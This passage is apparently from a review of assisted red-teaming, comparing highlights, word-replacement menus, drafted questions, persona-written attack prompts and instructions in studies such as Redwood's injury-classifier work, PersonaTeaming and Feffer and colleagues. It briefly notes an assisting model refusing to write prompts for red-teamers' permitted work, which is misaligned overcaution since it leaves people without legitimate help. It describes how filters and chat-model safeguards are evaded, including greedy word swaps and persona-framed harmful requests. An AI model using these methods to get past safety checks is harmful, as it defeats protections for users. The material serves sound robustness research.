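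Later trivia interfaces added more tools but little evidence about them. In *A novel interface for adversarial trivia question-writing*, Liu (2024) tested one with ten questions of his own. The machine's answers and highlights appeared as intended, but a feature meant to flag under-represented countries wrongly detected "Oman" in the word "Roman". *How the Advent of Ubiquitous Large Language Models both Stymie and Turbocharge* (2024) describes another interface, with built-in models similar to ChatGPT. Its designers expected question writers to use ChatGPT anyway and wanted to study the influence of such models.

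### A menu of words that lower the score

The main source for a timed comparison with and without hints is *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, by Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022). They worked at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, and wanted to make a system that almost never fails. They chose a task in which ordinary people could recognise a failure. A language model reads three sentences of a story and writes the next one, which must not introduce an injury to any character. A classifier scores each continuation for injury, and the system discards any that score above a threshold.

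The classifier was the target model, so a failure was an injurious continuation that it gave a low score. An injury had to be at least as bad as a bruise or a cut, and illness and death counted. A continuation also counted as injurious if it revealed that an earlier injury was worse than it had seemed.

The researchers collected failures in three rounds. In the first, people typed in their own stories and watched the classifier's score. They could submit a story if it scored below 0.05 and they believed it still contained an injury. In the second, GPT-3 paraphrased the results, and the researchers kept the paraphrases that still got past the classifier. In the third, contractors rewrote injurious stories with a new tool. Adding each round's examples to the training data produced three successors to the baseline classifier.

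The tool offered two kinds of hint:

- **Highlighting.** Yellow marked the words to which the score was most sensitive. Ziegler and colleagues used only the size of the gradient, so the colour didn't indicate whether a change would raise the score or lower it.
- **A replacement menu.** When the writer clicked on a word, or on the gap between two words, a separate language model proposed words that would plausibly fit there. The menu listed them in order of how much each would reduce the classifier's score. In a screenshot of the tool, one menu offers "blade", "scythe", "machete", "sword" and "mace", among others.

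Writers could ignore both and type whatever they liked.

The 0.05 limit was much looser than the thresholds of 0.0017 to 0.0021 that Ziegler and colleagues chose for the finished filters. Contractors could submit a story that scored 0.03 as training data, though a finished filter would have blocked it. In the main evaluation, contractors therefore had to get below the stricter thresholds, but the software rescaled the scores so that the limit still appeared as 0.05.

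### Greedy search with a person in charge

With the menu, attacking the classifier becomes a simple procedure. Let f(x) be the injury score of a story x:

1. Choose a word in x, perhaps a highlighted one.
2. Get a list of plausible replacements from the language model.
3. Compute f for the story with each replacement in turn.
4. Insert the replacement with the lowest score, and repeat until f(x) is below the limit.

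This is greedy search, because it takes the best single step each time without planning ahead. A program could run it on its own, but it would often lower the injury score the easiest way, by removing the injury. For example, it might change "tried to stab the man" to "tried to help the man". The classifier's low score would then be correct, so the story would no longer be a failure.

The person's main job is to reject replacements that remove the injury. She also repairs sentences that no longer make sense and decides where to edit next. Ziegler and colleagues also tried to train a language model to write attacks, but they had no automatic way to check whether a story really contained an injury, and the model's attempts lacked variety.

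A published log shows the division of labour. These are selected steps from an attack on the second classifier:

| Time | Edit | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 3:27 | Original story | 0.67 |
| 3:35 | Suggested words near the start | 0.27 |
| 3:42 | Many suggested words throughout | 0.066 |
| 3:42 | New clause, typed by hand | 0.11 |
| 3:46 | Many suggested words near the end | 0.0059 |
| 3:46 | Ending rewritten by hand | 0.072 |
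| 3:48 | More suggested words near the end | 0.0034 |
| 3:50 | Final edits, by hand and by menu | 0.002 |

Twice, the writer raised the score with a manual edit, and edits from the menu then brought it lower than before. A greedy search would not have taken those two steps and might have got stuck. The final score was just below 0.0021, the strict threshold for this classifier. The prose got worse, though. The original narrator expected to search over a hundred bodies, but by 3:49 he was "tearing around like a hundred mummified rotting bodies in that maze".

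### What the tool saved

Ziegler and colleagues timed contractors with and without the tool, against the baseline and against the final classifier. These are the average minutes per failure, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets:

| Classifier | Without the tool | With the tool | Speed-up from the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 20 (16–24) | 13 (12–14) | 20 / 13 = 1.5 |
| Final | 44 (31–67) | 26 (24–29) | 44 / 26 = 1.7 |
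| Robustness gain | 44 / 20 = 2.2 | 26 / 13 = 2.0 | |

The tool cut the time per failure by 35% on the baseline and by 41% on the final classifier. Contractors also found the task much more frustrating without it. Adversarial training roughly doubled the time an attack took, with or without the tool.

Ziegler and colleagues give an interval of 1.5 to 3.5 for the robustness gain without the tool. The other intervals can be estimated from the table if the errors in the four averages are independent. The gain with the tool is then about 1.8 to 2.3, and the speed-up is about 1.2 to 1.9 on the baseline and 1.1 to 2.5 on the final classifier. The tool therefore probably helped in both cases, but the data can't show whether it helped more against the stronger classifier.

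The times also show why a robustness comparison needs the same assistance for both classifiers. If an organiser attacked the baseline by hand and the final classifier with the tool, the time would rise only from 20 minutes to 26, and they might conclude that training had achieved little. If they used the tool only on the baseline, the time would rise from 13 minutes to 44, a factor of 3.4. Pay rates would also need updating. The pricing example in the previous section used the baseline times, which gave a break-even bonus factor of 0.65 for assisted failures. The final classifier's times would give 26 / 44, or 0.59.

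The experiment tested the highlighting and the menu only together, and Ziegler and colleagues left testing them separately to future work. The menu could account for the entire benefit, since it computes the effect of each replacement directly, while the highlighting only suggests where to look. The tool also gave contractors an injurious story to start from. If contractors without the tool had to invent their own, as in the first round, some of the time saved came from the starting text.

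A failure that takes 26 minutes to find may also be mild. Most of the contractors' examples involved indirect injuries, such as a text message that implies a miscarriage. One researcher used the same tool for about an hour and found a story that the classifier had passed as safe, in which a man's heart explodes and he dies instantly. The labelling may have made the contractors look more successful than they were, because a mix-up removed the "Unsure" option from the test data and many borderline stories were labelled as injuries. Redwood's later retrospective on the project bears on how the tool shaped the sample.

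The longer attack times didn't come with a measurable improvement on ordinary text. In a test on about 100,000 continuations not designed as attacks, each of the four classifiers missed two or three of the 2,447 injuries. With so few misses, a real improvement would have been hard to detect.

### Attacks aimed at one classifier, tried on the others

In the main evaluation, Ziegler and colleagues randomly assigned each contractor one of four classifiers every day, without saying which. Contractors spent about the same total time on each classifier, and other people checked that the contractors' stories contained injuries. The researchers then ran all four classifiers on all four sets of attacks.

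Each classifier missed every attack in its own set, because the tool accepted only stories that got past it. The informative results are from the other sets:

- Later classifiers missed fewer of the attacks aimed at other classifiers.
- The final classifier held up well against attacks aimed at its predecessors.
- Attacks aimed at the final classifier worked almost as well on the earlier ones.

Most attacks on the final classifier also worked against the baseline, so the final classifier's remaining weaknesses were largely ones that the baseline already had, rather than new ones created by adversarial training. Old attacks are a poor test of a new classifier because they mostly exploit weaknesses that training has since reduced. A low failure rate on them is therefore weak evidence about the weaknesses that remain.

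The four classifiers had the same design and shared most of their training data, which probably explains why attacks carried over between them. The trivia models were more varied, and some attacks did not carry over. Organisers therefore can't assume that hints from a single model will produce failures that other systems share.

### Highlights and menus in word-level attacks

Researchers have studied similar hints in word-level attacks, where the attacker may replace individual words but can't add or remove any. In *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification*, Mozes, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) asked 43 crowdworkers to make a classifier mistake positive film reviews for negative ones, or the reverse, while keeping the meaning and grammar intact. Workers saw the model's prediction after each attempt. They also saw highlights, which they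 could switch off, showing how much each word affected the model's confidence. The software computed these by replacing each word with a meaningless token and measuring the change in confidence. This method needs no access to the model's internals, but it takes one query per word.

The workers changed the model's prediction on 48.8% of 170 reviews. When other people rated the successful rewrites, only 58% still had their original sentiment, so roughly 28% of all attempts produced a valid failure. An automated greedy attack called TextFooler changed 99.4% of the predictions, and 93% of its successes kept their sentiment. Putting a person in charge of the search therefore doesn't guarantee that the meaning is preserved, since someone under pressure to change the prediction may stretch what counts as the same meaning. In one published example, a worker changed one of the "dullest" films to one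 of the "simplest". Redwood's practice of having other people check each story is therefore necessary even when the attacker is human.

The workers needed far fewer queries than TextFooler, with an average of 10.9 per valid success against 515. But the workers' figure excludes the queries used to compute the highlights. A single set of highlights for a 200-word review takes about 200 queries, and counting these would remove much of the workers' advantage.

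In *Identifying Human Strategies for Generating Word-Level Adversarial Examples*, Mozes, Kleinberg and Griffin (2022) went back to these data to see whether people had focused on the highlighted words. Attacks succeeded more often when the replaced words had high saliency (correlation 0.26), but a word's saliency had almost no relation to how early a worker replaced it (correlation −0.05). Mozes and colleagues acknowledge that they can't be sure whether the workers used the highlighting at all.

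The first correlation would probably appear even if nobody had seen a highlight. Salient words are defined as those whose removal changes the prediction most, so replacing them should work better however the attacker chose them. In a film review, they are also likely to be words such as "dreadful" and "boring", which most people would try first. The study had no group working without highlights, which it would have needed to test whether the highlights helped.

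You and Lowd (2022), in *Towards Stronger Adversarial Baselines Through Human-AI Collaboration*, designed an interface that comes closer to separating highlights from menus. It has four modes:

| Mode | What the person gets | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| Auto | A finished attack from an algorithm | Rates it |
| Manual | The model's prediction | Rewrites the text alone |
| Select | Up to five key words, each with a menu of replacements | Picks from the menus or types another word |
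| Saliency | Highlights that update with each edit | Changes any words |

In one of their examples, an algorithm attacked a positive film summary that mentioned Pabst Blue Ribbon beer by changing the name to "Pabst disconsolate Ribbon beer". The change turned the model's prediction negative, but the new phrase made no sense. A person who saw which words mattered to the model wrote "Pabst cheap beer", which made sense and fooled the model just as well.

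In a pilot with 532 examples, the two assisted modes succeeded about as often as the algorithms, and Manual did worse than the other three. Attacks that people wrote or edited were also rated higher for grammar and plausibility than the automated ones. But You and Lowd were their own participants and rated their own work, so they knew which modes they expected to do best. They had planned a study with about 54 recruits but had not yet run it. Even that study would not fully separate the two kinds of hint, because Select limits a person to five words while Saliency lets them change any number.

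## Suggested texts that people may edit

A starting text gives the participant a complete draft to edit, such as a review sentence, a question or an attack prompt, whereas a replacement menu offers changes to one word at a time. The draft saves her from having to invent a text and may lead her to failures she wouldn't have thought of.

### Editing real sentences

The easiest drafts to obtain are existing texts. *DynaSent* (Potts, Geiger and colleagues, 2020) tried them in the sentiment task on Dynabench mentioned in the first section. A worker picked a label, such as "positive", and had up to ten attempts to write a sentence that people would give that label but the target model would not. The task paid $0.30, plus a $0.30 bonus if validation confirmed that the sentence had fooled the model. Some workers started with an empty box and others with a sentence from a Yelp review.

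In small pilots, the edited sentences were longer and more varied. Longer texts contain more distinct words anyway, so Potts and colleagues sampled 100 sentences from each group, took five words from each sentence, counted the distinct words, and repeated this 500 times. The edited sentences still had a much larger vocabulary, closer to that of real reviews. This isn't very surprising, since many of their words came from the reviewers.

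Many workers who started with an empty box found that they could fool the model by reporting someone else's opinion and then denying it, as in "They said it would be great, but they were wrong". Dozens of their sentences use this trick, and a model trained on them might learn to treat "they said" as a sign of a bad review. Giving workers a new sentence to edit in each task should make one trick harder to reuse, but there is no matching count for the edited sentences.

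Kiela and colleagues, describing the same comparison, say that workers generally made substantial edits. The measurements in *DynaSent* show two clusters, one of sentences with a few small changes and one of sentences that kept little of the original. Almost nobody submitted the original unchanged. Potts and colleagues add that almost nobody ignored it completely, but that is harder to tell from their measure, which is the number of edits needed to turn one sentence into the other, relative to length. Two unrelated English sentences usually share enough letters to score below the maximum, so some workers in the second cluster may have ignored the original.

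Potts and colleagues then dropped the empty box and used only edited sentences in their test data. About 19% of all the sentences in that round fooled the model, but the paper doesn't report a separate rate for each group. The pilots therefore show that starting sentences changed what people wrote, but not whether starting sentences made errors quicker to find.

### A generator that drafts questions

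Existing text doesn't suit every task. A reading-comprehension question has to match its passage, and a new passage has no questions yet. *Models in the Loop* uses generative annotation assistants, which Bartolo and colleagues built to draft questions on demand.

A worker read a passage from Wikipedia and had to write five questions, marking the answer to each. With the assistant, she highlighted an answer and pressed a button to get a draft question. She could edit it, ask for another or write her own. Suggestions were free and unlimited. In the ferry passage from the first section, she might highlight "1946" and get "When did Ruth Lind buy a replacement?" If the target model answered that correctly, she could change it to "In which year could passengers cross again?"

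The generator learned to write questions from SQuAD, AdversarialQA, or both. SQuAD is a standard collection of ordinary questions, and AdversarialQA consists of the questions that people wrote to fool models for *Beat the AI*.

The software also chose which drafts to show first in one of three ways:

- by likelihood, starting with the questions to which the generator gave the highest probability, which tend to be fluent and simple
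- by target-model error, starting with the questions where the target model's answer had the least overlap with the highlighted one
- by uncertainty, starting with the questions where the target model had the least confidence in its answer

A draft question chosen because the target model's answer didn't match the highlighted one may be a bad question. If the highlighted answer is wrong, even a correct reply from the model counts as a mismatch. Bartolo and colleagues hoped workers would find it easier to fix such a draft than to make a good but easy question harder.

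In some settings, the software suggested the answer as well as the question. This made twenty settings in total:

| What workers did | Settings |
|---|---|
| Wrote ordinary or adversarial questions without the assistant | 2 |
| Wrote ordinary questions with drafts from the SQuAD generator | 3 |
| Wrote adversarial questions with drafts | 9 |
| Wrote adversarial questions with drafts and suggested answers | 6 |

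Bartolo and colleagues assigned workers to settings at random and collected 2,000 validated questions in each. Pay rates were the same in every setting, except for a bonus for confirmed errors in the adversarial ones. Earnings still differed, because workers whose assistant made errors easier to find collected more bonuses.

### How quickly workers found errors

The unassisted baseline was an error rate of 1.86%, at 4,863 seconds per validated error. These are the figures with the assistant, with the seconds in brackets:

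| Drafts chosen by | SQuAD generator | AdversarialQA generator | Combined generator | AdversarialQA, with answers | Combined, with answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | 2.25% (3,501) | 3.09% (2,458) | 2.64% (2,724) | 5.63% (988) | 2.90% (2,196) |
| Target-model error | 4.66% (1,750) | 6.30% (1,262) | 4.86% (1,922) | 9.46% (668) | 9.53% (785) |
| Uncertainty | 2.41% (3,317) | 5.20% (1,776) | 4.87% (1,690) | 7.80% (854) | 4.48% (1,841) |

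All fifteen settings beat unassisted writing on both measures. The fastest cut the time per validated error from 81 minutes to 11. As noted in the first section, the published times don't quite match the error rates, but dividing the median time per question by the error rate also gives about a sevenfold improvement. By the calculation used earlier to price a tool, the break-even bonus for an assisted error would be 14% of the full amount (668 seconds / 4,863 seconds).

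Most of this improvement came from a higher error rate, not faster writing. The median time per question fell from 61.5 seconds to 44.2 in the fastest setting, but it rose in several settings without suggested answers. Workers given uncertain drafts from the AdversarialQA generator took 72.1 seconds per question, presumably because the drafts were complicated. Suggested answers reduced the time per question in all six comparisons and raised the error rate in five.

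The settings for ordinary questions help separate the effect of the drafts from the effect of trying to fool the model. In these settings, workers didn't see the target model's answers and had no bonus for beating it. Without drafts, 0.63% of their questions led to confirmed model errors. With drafts chosen by target-model error, the rate was 4.02%, more than double the rate for unassisted workers who were trying to fool the model.

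In such a setting the software has often found a candidate error before the worker does anything, and her job is to decide whether the question is fair and repair it if it isn't. Bartolo and colleagues liken writing with suggested answers to validation, so it is unclear how much the writer still adds. Sending drafts straight to the validators would have tested this, but none of the twenty settings did so.

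Workers also wrote some questions without the assistant. They asked for an average of 0.67 drafts per question when the software ranked drafts by likelihood, so they must have written at least a third of those questions without one. The average was 0.87 when the software chose drafts by target-model error. The results therefore measure the effect of having the assistant available. Bartolo and colleagues don't report how much of each draft workers kept.

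### Training on the assisted questions

Since the questions were meant as training data, Bartolo and colleagues trained a separate question-answering model on each set of 2,000 and tested all twenty. They scored answers by F1, which combines precision, the share of words in the model's answer that are correct, with recall, the share of words in the correct answer that the model gave:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

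If the right answer is "1946" and the model returns "in 1946", the answer's precision is 1/2 and its recall is 1, so it scores 2 × 0.5 × 1 / 1.5 = 67%. A model's score on a test set is the average over all the questions in the set.

The tests included SQuAD and three sets from AdversarialQA, which people had written against models called BiDAF, BERT and RoBERTa, from weakest to strongest. The last test was the average over twelve datasets from MRQA, a contest about how well question-answering systems cope with unfamiliar data. The table shows a selection of settings:

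| Training questions | SQuAD | BiDAF set | BERT set | RoBERTa set | MRQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, unassisted | 85.7 | 43.5 | 28.3 | 21.1 | 52.0 |
| Ordinary, drafts by target-model error | 84.7 | 45.5 | 26.1 | 20.0 | 54.3 |
| Adversarial, unassisted | 85.0 | 53.0 | 34.2 | 26.9 | 58.8 |
| Adversarial, SQuAD generator, uncertainty | 86.1 | 51.8 | 31.1 | 24.4 | 58.4 |
| Adversarial, AdversarialQA generator with answers, likelihood | 83.8 | 49.7 | 40.3 | 30.7 | 55.9 |
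| Adversarial, AdversarialQA generator with answers, target-model error | 83.9 | 48.7 | 36.2 | 30.3 | 55.2 |

The largest gain from assistance was 6.1 points on the BERT set, from 34.2 to 40.3. But every assisted adversarial setting scored below unassisted adversarial writing on the BiDAF set and on MRQA. The setting in the last row found errors fastest but was not the best for training.

A high error rate does not guarantee good training data. Ordinary, non-adversarial questions written with drafts chosen because the target model got them wrong fooled the model more than twice as often as unassisted adversarial questions did. Yet the model trained on them did worse on all five tests than the one trained on the unassisted adversarial questions. At an error rate of 9.5%, only about 190 of the 2,000 questions fooled the model. The rest also shape the trained model, and people who are trying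 to beat a model probably write harder questions even when they fail.

The data used to train the draft generator also mattered. All six settings with the AdversarialQA generator beat unassisted adversarial writing on the BERT and RoBERTa test sets, by an average of 3.2 and 2.5 points respectively. All three settings with the SQuAD generator did worse than unassisted writing on both. The AdversarialQA generator was trained on data from the same project that produced these test sets, so it may have passed on the style of their questions as well as their difficulty. Bartolo and colleagues likewise observe that assistance works best when the test resembles the generator's training data.

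Some of these differences are probably noise. Bartolo and colleagues report no repeated training runs, confidence intervals or significance tests for the scores. Each AdversarialQA test set has about 1,000 questions, so the difference between two models has a standard error of up to about 2 points from sampling alone. Training a model again on the same 2,000 questions could also change its score. The gain of 6.1 is the best of fifteen results, so it probably includes some luck. The losses could be exaggerated, because all fifteen settings are compared with a single unassisted result, and they would all look worse if that result was high by chance.

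A second set of results in the paper's appendix gives a partial check. Bartolo and colleagues added 2,000 SQuAD questions to each training set and trained the models again. These are the results relative to unassisted adversarial writing:

| Test set | Assisted adversarial settings ahead, original training | Ahead, with SQuAD questions added |
|---|---|---|
| BiDAF set | 0 of 15 | 10 of 15 |
| MRQA | 0 of 15 | 2 of 15 |

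The loss on the BiDAF set disappeared in most settings, but the loss on MRQA mostly remained. On the BERT set, all six settings with the AdversarialQA generator still beat unassisted writing, and the best assisted setting was now 9.3 points ahead of it.

The MRQA loss also depends on which datasets are counted. The contest classes six of its twelve datasets as out-of-domain because they differ from the data it provided for training. On those six, unassisted adversarial writing and the best assisted setting both average about 55.7. In the original results, that assisted setting averages 2 points lower across all twelve datasets, and more than half of the gap comes from SearchQA, where it scored 23.5 and unassisted writing scored 36.6. So the gains on the hardest questions are probably real when the drafts come from similar questions, but it's doubtful that assistance makes a model generally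 worse on unfamiliar data.

### Four rounds of a hate-speech dataset

In *Improving Adversarial Data Collection by Supporting Annotators*, Goldzycher, Röttger and Schneider (2024) tried a different way of helping annotators in each round of building GAHD, a German hate speech dataset. The target model classified texts as hate speech or not, and the researchers retrained it after every round. Seven annotators, all students or university employees, worked 30 hours each, and two more joined for the last round.

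In the first round, annotators wrote examples without further help. In the second, the researchers machine-translated English examples that people had written to fool another classifier, and kept those for which the German model's prediction differed from the original label. Annotators checked whether the translations still made sense and were labelled correctly, and could write new examples inspired by them.

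For the third round, the researchers ran the classifier on a million sentences from German newspapers. Newspapers rarely print hate speech, so most of the 8,056 sentences it flagged were likely to be false alarms. Annotators checked 3,227 of them, starting with those the classifier was most confident about. They marked 87 as hate speech, and an expert disagreed with 40 of these decisions.

The fourth round most resembled *DynaSent*'s editing task. Each annotator received about 300 difficult examples from earlier rounds and had to edit them to turn hate speech into acceptable text or acceptable text into hate speech.

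To compare the rounds fairly, Goldzycher and colleagues added 800 examples from each to the original training data and averaged the results over ten runs. One of their tests was the German version of HateCheck, a collection of short texts that each test a particular ability, such as recognising a threat. The classifier had 76.8% accuracy on it without any of the new examples. The last column shows the change in percentage points:

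| Round | Help | Examples | Hate speech | Fooled the model | Change on HateCheck |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 2,175 | 46.0% | 41.3% | +2.8 |
| 2 | Translated attacks | 4,134 | 73.6% | Nearly all translations, 34.5% of new examples | +1.2 |
| 3 | Newspaper sentences | 3,227 | 1.5% | Nearly all | −2.1 |
| 4 | Examples to modify | 1,460 | 39.4% | 37.8% of modified examples | +1.3 |
| All | 800 from the four rounds mixed | | | | +9.8 |

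The near-perfect rates in the second and third rounds don't measure the annotators' performance, because the software had already removed every example the model got right. These two rounds produced two-thirds of the dataset but were less useful on their own than the examples people wrote. The mixture did far better than any single round. Adding the full training set, almost ten times as large, raised accuracy by only a little more, 12.2 points.

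The balance of labels explains part of this. The newspaper sentences are almost all harmless, and adding them made the classifier less likely to label text as hate speech. Its accuracy rose by 45 points on neutral statements about minority groups but fell by 31 on implicit insults. The translations, which were mostly hateful, had the opposite effect: accuracy fell by 31 points on neutral statements and rose by 23 on implicit insults. A mixture avoids both extremes, but the first and fourth rounds were also fairly balanced and gained much less than the mixture, so variety seems to have helped as well.

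Goldzycher and colleagues conclude that support makes collection more efficient. This is plausible, since checking a sentence is usually quicker than inventing one, but they don't report how long each round took. The success rate of the examples people wrote fell over the rounds, but each round had a stronger target model, so the fall doesn't show that the support failed.

### Attack prompts written by a persona

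For chat models, a draft is often a complete attack prompt. In PersonaTeaming, Deng and colleagues have a language model rewrite a harmful request from a standard list as a particular person might ask it. Expert personas have a profession and a motive, such as a political strategist who wants to shape policy. User personas are ordinary people, such as a yoga instructor. The software can use a fixed persona or generate one to suit each request.

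They first tested the method without human red-teamers. The baseline was RainbowPlus, an automated system that rewrites requests by combining risk categories with attack styles, such as misspelling. They added personas to it and attacked six models from the GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Qwen2.5 families. The diversity score is higher when the prompts have fewer words in common:

| Method | Successful attacks | Diversity |
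|---|---|---|
| RainbowPlus alone | 15.3% | 0.592 |
| With a historical revisionist | 25.7% | 0.580 |
| With generated experts | 22.3% | 0.632 |
| With a stay-at-home mother | 14.3% | 0.565 |
| With a yoga instructor | 13.3% | 0.633 |
| With generated users | 16.0% | 0.670 |

Generated experts gave the best combination of success and diversity. In an earlier version of the work, from 2025, Deng and colleagues found that generated experts also beat the baseline when they replaced its categories and styles, while generated users on their own did worse than the baseline. Deng and colleagues suggest that a persona's motives make attacks succeed and that details of everyday life make them varied. The results for the two fixed users only partly support the second suggestion, because the prompts written for the stay-at-home mother were less diverse than the baseline's.

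These figures are less reliable than validated error rates. GPT-4o wrote the prompts and judged whether each reply was unsafe, and it was also one of the six targets. The diversity score measures vocabulary, so two prompts can score as different and still exploit the same weakness. Deng and colleagues also warn that generated personas can be stereotypical and are no substitute for people's actual experience.

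### How red-teamers used the personas

They then built an interface in which people write their own personas and can edit the resulting prompts, rewrite the persona or ask for ideas. Eleven people who evaluate generative AI systems for a living tried it. These participants first spent about 10 minutes attacking a model by hand, then 10 minutes with preset risk categories and attack styles, and finally 30 minutes with the persona interface.

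Participants mostly used the drafts as a source of ideas. One participant described themselves as a product designer, and the software drafted a request in which a designer, frustrated by time spent on accessibility, asked for a speech against the needs of disabled people. The draft got past the model's safeguards, and the participant said they would not have thought of it. Another participant saw a suggestion to use a persona's technical skill and did the opposite, writing as a researcher who lacked technical support and was short of time, which also worked.

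All but one of the participants wrote a persona based on themselves, usually including their own hobbies and background. They were more reluctant to push towards harmful content when writing in the first person than when writing about someone else. One said that writing "I" felt too close. Fictional personas may therefore help people test areas they would otherwise avoid, though the results may be less like what real users write. One participant thought most of the drafts sounded like outsiders describing a group rather than members of it.

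The study's main quantitative result is that participants who made more edits to the drafts had more successful attacks (correlation 0.79), while those who wrote more personas had fewer (−0.68). Deng and colleagues infer that continuing to work on a draft is more productive than writing another persona. But each edited prompt is another chance to succeed, so the number of successes would tend to rise with the number of edits even if editing never improved a prompt. And since everyone had about 30 minutes, time spent on personas left less for attacks. The success rate per attempt would be a better measure.

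The data also have problems. Deng and colleagues report that the participant who wrote the most personas had no successes, but elsewhere they describe a successful attack by the same person. With only eleven participants, most comparisons were too weak to interpret. Deng and colleagues chose to report the relationships that looked robust, which makes a chance finding more likely, and they present these relationships as hypotheses for a larger study.

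The study also cannot show whether the interface made people better at red-teaming. Everyone used it last, after practising by hand and seeing a list of attack styles, and had three times as long with it. The researchers acknowledge that the order is a problem and recommend a controlled experiment.

### Filling gaps in a set of prompts

Another tool helps people extend an existing set of attacks. In *Exploring Empty Spaces*, Yeh, Ren and colleagues (2024) gave 18 professional red-teamers at Apple a map of 1,000 harmful prompts that placed similar prompts close together. Participants looked for areas with few prompts, then generated new ones by giving a language model an instruction (such as to change the tone), by blending two existing prompts, or by adding a concept to one. The tool suggested instructions, blends and concepts.

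The 18 participants produced 1,218 prompts, about 68 each, in about 24 minutes per person. Fourteen found instructions to the language model the most useful method. All of them used at least one suggested instruction, but only eight tried writing their own. One participant complained that the results were repetitive because the model kept the sentence structure so similar. For six participants, the assisting model sometimes refused to write harmful prompts, a problem specific to red-teaming.

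Yeh and colleagues had no unassisted group, and they measured the number of prompts and participants' opinions rather than successful attacks. The number of prompts is a poor measure of productivity here because participants chose how many each click produced. Participants removed only about 5% of the results, although one estimated that 20% to 50% of the output from blending and adding concepts was relevant. If that estimate is roughly right, participants kept many prompts they would not have written themselves, which matters for the sample bias discussed later.

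## Instructions, examples and tool rules in red-teaming of chat models

Red-teamers who start with an empty chat window, without a persona or a draft to edit, still have some help. The organiser has usually told them which harms to look for and what counts as a success, and may have suggested topics or shown them a sample attack. These instructions are very easy to change, yet until recently hardly anyone had tested the effects of changing them.

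### Instructions for 324 crowdworkers

Ganguli and colleagues published their instructions in full. They asked workers to be creative and to ask open-ended questions about sensitive subjects rather than try to elicit obvious profanity. They suggested four topics: how the model portrays people from different cultures, casual chats that might drift into inappropriate remarks, requests for help with a crime, and offensive views elicited without asking for them directly. Workers could also choose their own topics. They typed a short plan before each conversation and were supposed to stick to one topic.

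The interface also helped by showing workers two replies at every turn, which gave them two chances to find a harmful one. Ganguli and colleagues say this doubled the speed of the search, but the real gain was probably smaller because two replies to the same message are often similar.

Of the 324 workers, 307 came from Mechanical Turk and earned the fixed rate given in the first section for each set of five conversations. They could finish at least two sets an hour and so earn $15 or more. The other 17 came from Upwork, a marketplace for freelancers, and earned $20 an hour. Paying by the set rewards speed, so some workers wrote one request for insults and reused it, changing only the group of people to be insulted.

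The instructions also affected what was missing from the data. The models were trained partly on computer code, but nobody asked them to write a malicious program. Ganguli and colleagues could have mentioned code in the instructions, but they kept the list short to encourage creativity, and they say they don't know the right balance between guidance and creativity.

Ganguli and colleagues also left "harmful" undefined. When three reviewers rated 1,000 of the conversations again, their agreement on how successful the attacks were was only 0.32, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Reducing the ratings to success or failure raised it to 0.49. The missing definition may not explain the low agreement, because they say their result is in line with an earlier project at Meta, whose instructions did define hate speech, personal attacks and profanity.

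### Forty-five versions of the same task

The 228 cases in the review by Feffer and colleagues consist of 38 exercises with human red-teamers and 190 automated methods. Their instructions differ along thirteen dimensions. Four concern the text itself: how narrowly it names a harm, how long it is, whether it has examples and whether it defines harm. The other nine describe the exercise around it:

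- who takes part, and whether they also judge the results
- which system they attack, and how they reach it
- what is off limits, and how much time or how many queries they get
- how the organiser scores success, and what form reports must take
- whether people work at the same time, and what they earn

Feffer and colleagues then ran an experiment on the four text dimensions. They started from five real sets of instructions, written by Anthropic (those of Ganguli and colleagues), Meta, the Korean university KAIST, the security company Gray Swan and the UK AI Security Institute:

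| Source | Words | Examples | Definition of harm | Limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 169 | Four topics | None | None |
| Meta | 138 | None | Three categories | No clearly offensive wording, 30 words per message |
| KAIST | 73 | None, but hint cards | None | None |
| Gray Swan | 159 | None | None | No destructive actions |
| UK AI Security Institute | 373 | Some | Several categories | Detailed rules |

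A language model rewrote each set for three kinds of harm (to people's autonomy, to their bodies or property, and to their mental health) and three levels of detail. This gave 5 × 3 × 3 = 45 versions. The same model wrote 100 attacks from each version, and a standard automated method refined them. Feffer and colleagues sent every attack to five models whose weights are public, for a total of 22,500. Another model scored the replies from 1 to 10, and a score of 6 or more counted as a success. After they dropped failed responses, 20,812 results remained:

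| Property | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Examples | 21.7% with, 14.4% without |
| Definition of harm | 15.1% with, 18.7% without |
| Length | 18.0% short, 14.9% medium, 19.2% long |
| Detail about the harm | 18.3% low, 16.1% medium, 17.3% high |

Feffer and colleagues suggest that an example gives the attacker a pattern to imitate, whereas a formal definition may trigger a refusal. Short instructions may let the attacker use what it already knows, and long ones may supply useful context. Medium-length instructions may do neither well.

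### How far to trust the effects

The attackers in this experiment were language models, so we can only infer how people would respond. A person who reads an example may well copy it, as the model did. But if definitions lowered success because the attacking model became reluctant, there is no reason to expect the same from a paid red-teamer, who might use the definition to work out what earns money. A little evidence comes from people. *Organization Matters* (Ren, Cheon and Li, 2025) cites a study by Dominique and colleagues in which prompt templates improved the performance of red-teamers without expertise. Feffer and colleagues themselves say that simulations can't replace research with human participants.

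Even for language models, the effects of examples and definitions are uncertain, because each estimate comes from comparing only five templates. Two templates have examples and two have definitions. The UK AI Security Institute's template has both, so the difference between these two groups comes from Anthropic's and Meta's templates. If each template supplied about the same number of usable attacks, attacks based on Anthropic's instructions succeeded about 13 percentage points more often than those based on Meta's, which is twice the gap between the groups' success rates (21.7% and 15.1%). The definitions may have caused some of this difference, but Meta's instructions also ban offensive wording and limit messages to 30 words, and either rule could have weakened the attacks.

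A template without examples can still give participants hints. Feffer and colleagues counted the KAIST template among those without examples, but it tells participants who get stuck to consult a "Strategy Hint Card".

Feffer and colleagues repeated the experiment with a stronger attacking model, and success rates rose. But when the analysis allowed for other differences between the five templates, the effect of examples was borderline significant and the effect of definitions could easily have been due to chance. Both became highly significant when they stopped allowing for those differences. They did so because five templates are too few to separate the effects of examples and definitions from those of a template's other features, but for the same reason the larger effects aren't convincing.

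The comparison between levels of detail has a similar weakness, because more detailed instructions also changed the subject. For autonomy, the low level named loss of autonomy in general, the medium level named copyright violations, and the high level added a request for a long passage from a particular novel. Success fell from 19.2% at the low level to 15.3% at the high level, which may only mean that it is harder to get models to copy novels. For psychological harm, the high level had the highest success rate, at 22.7%.

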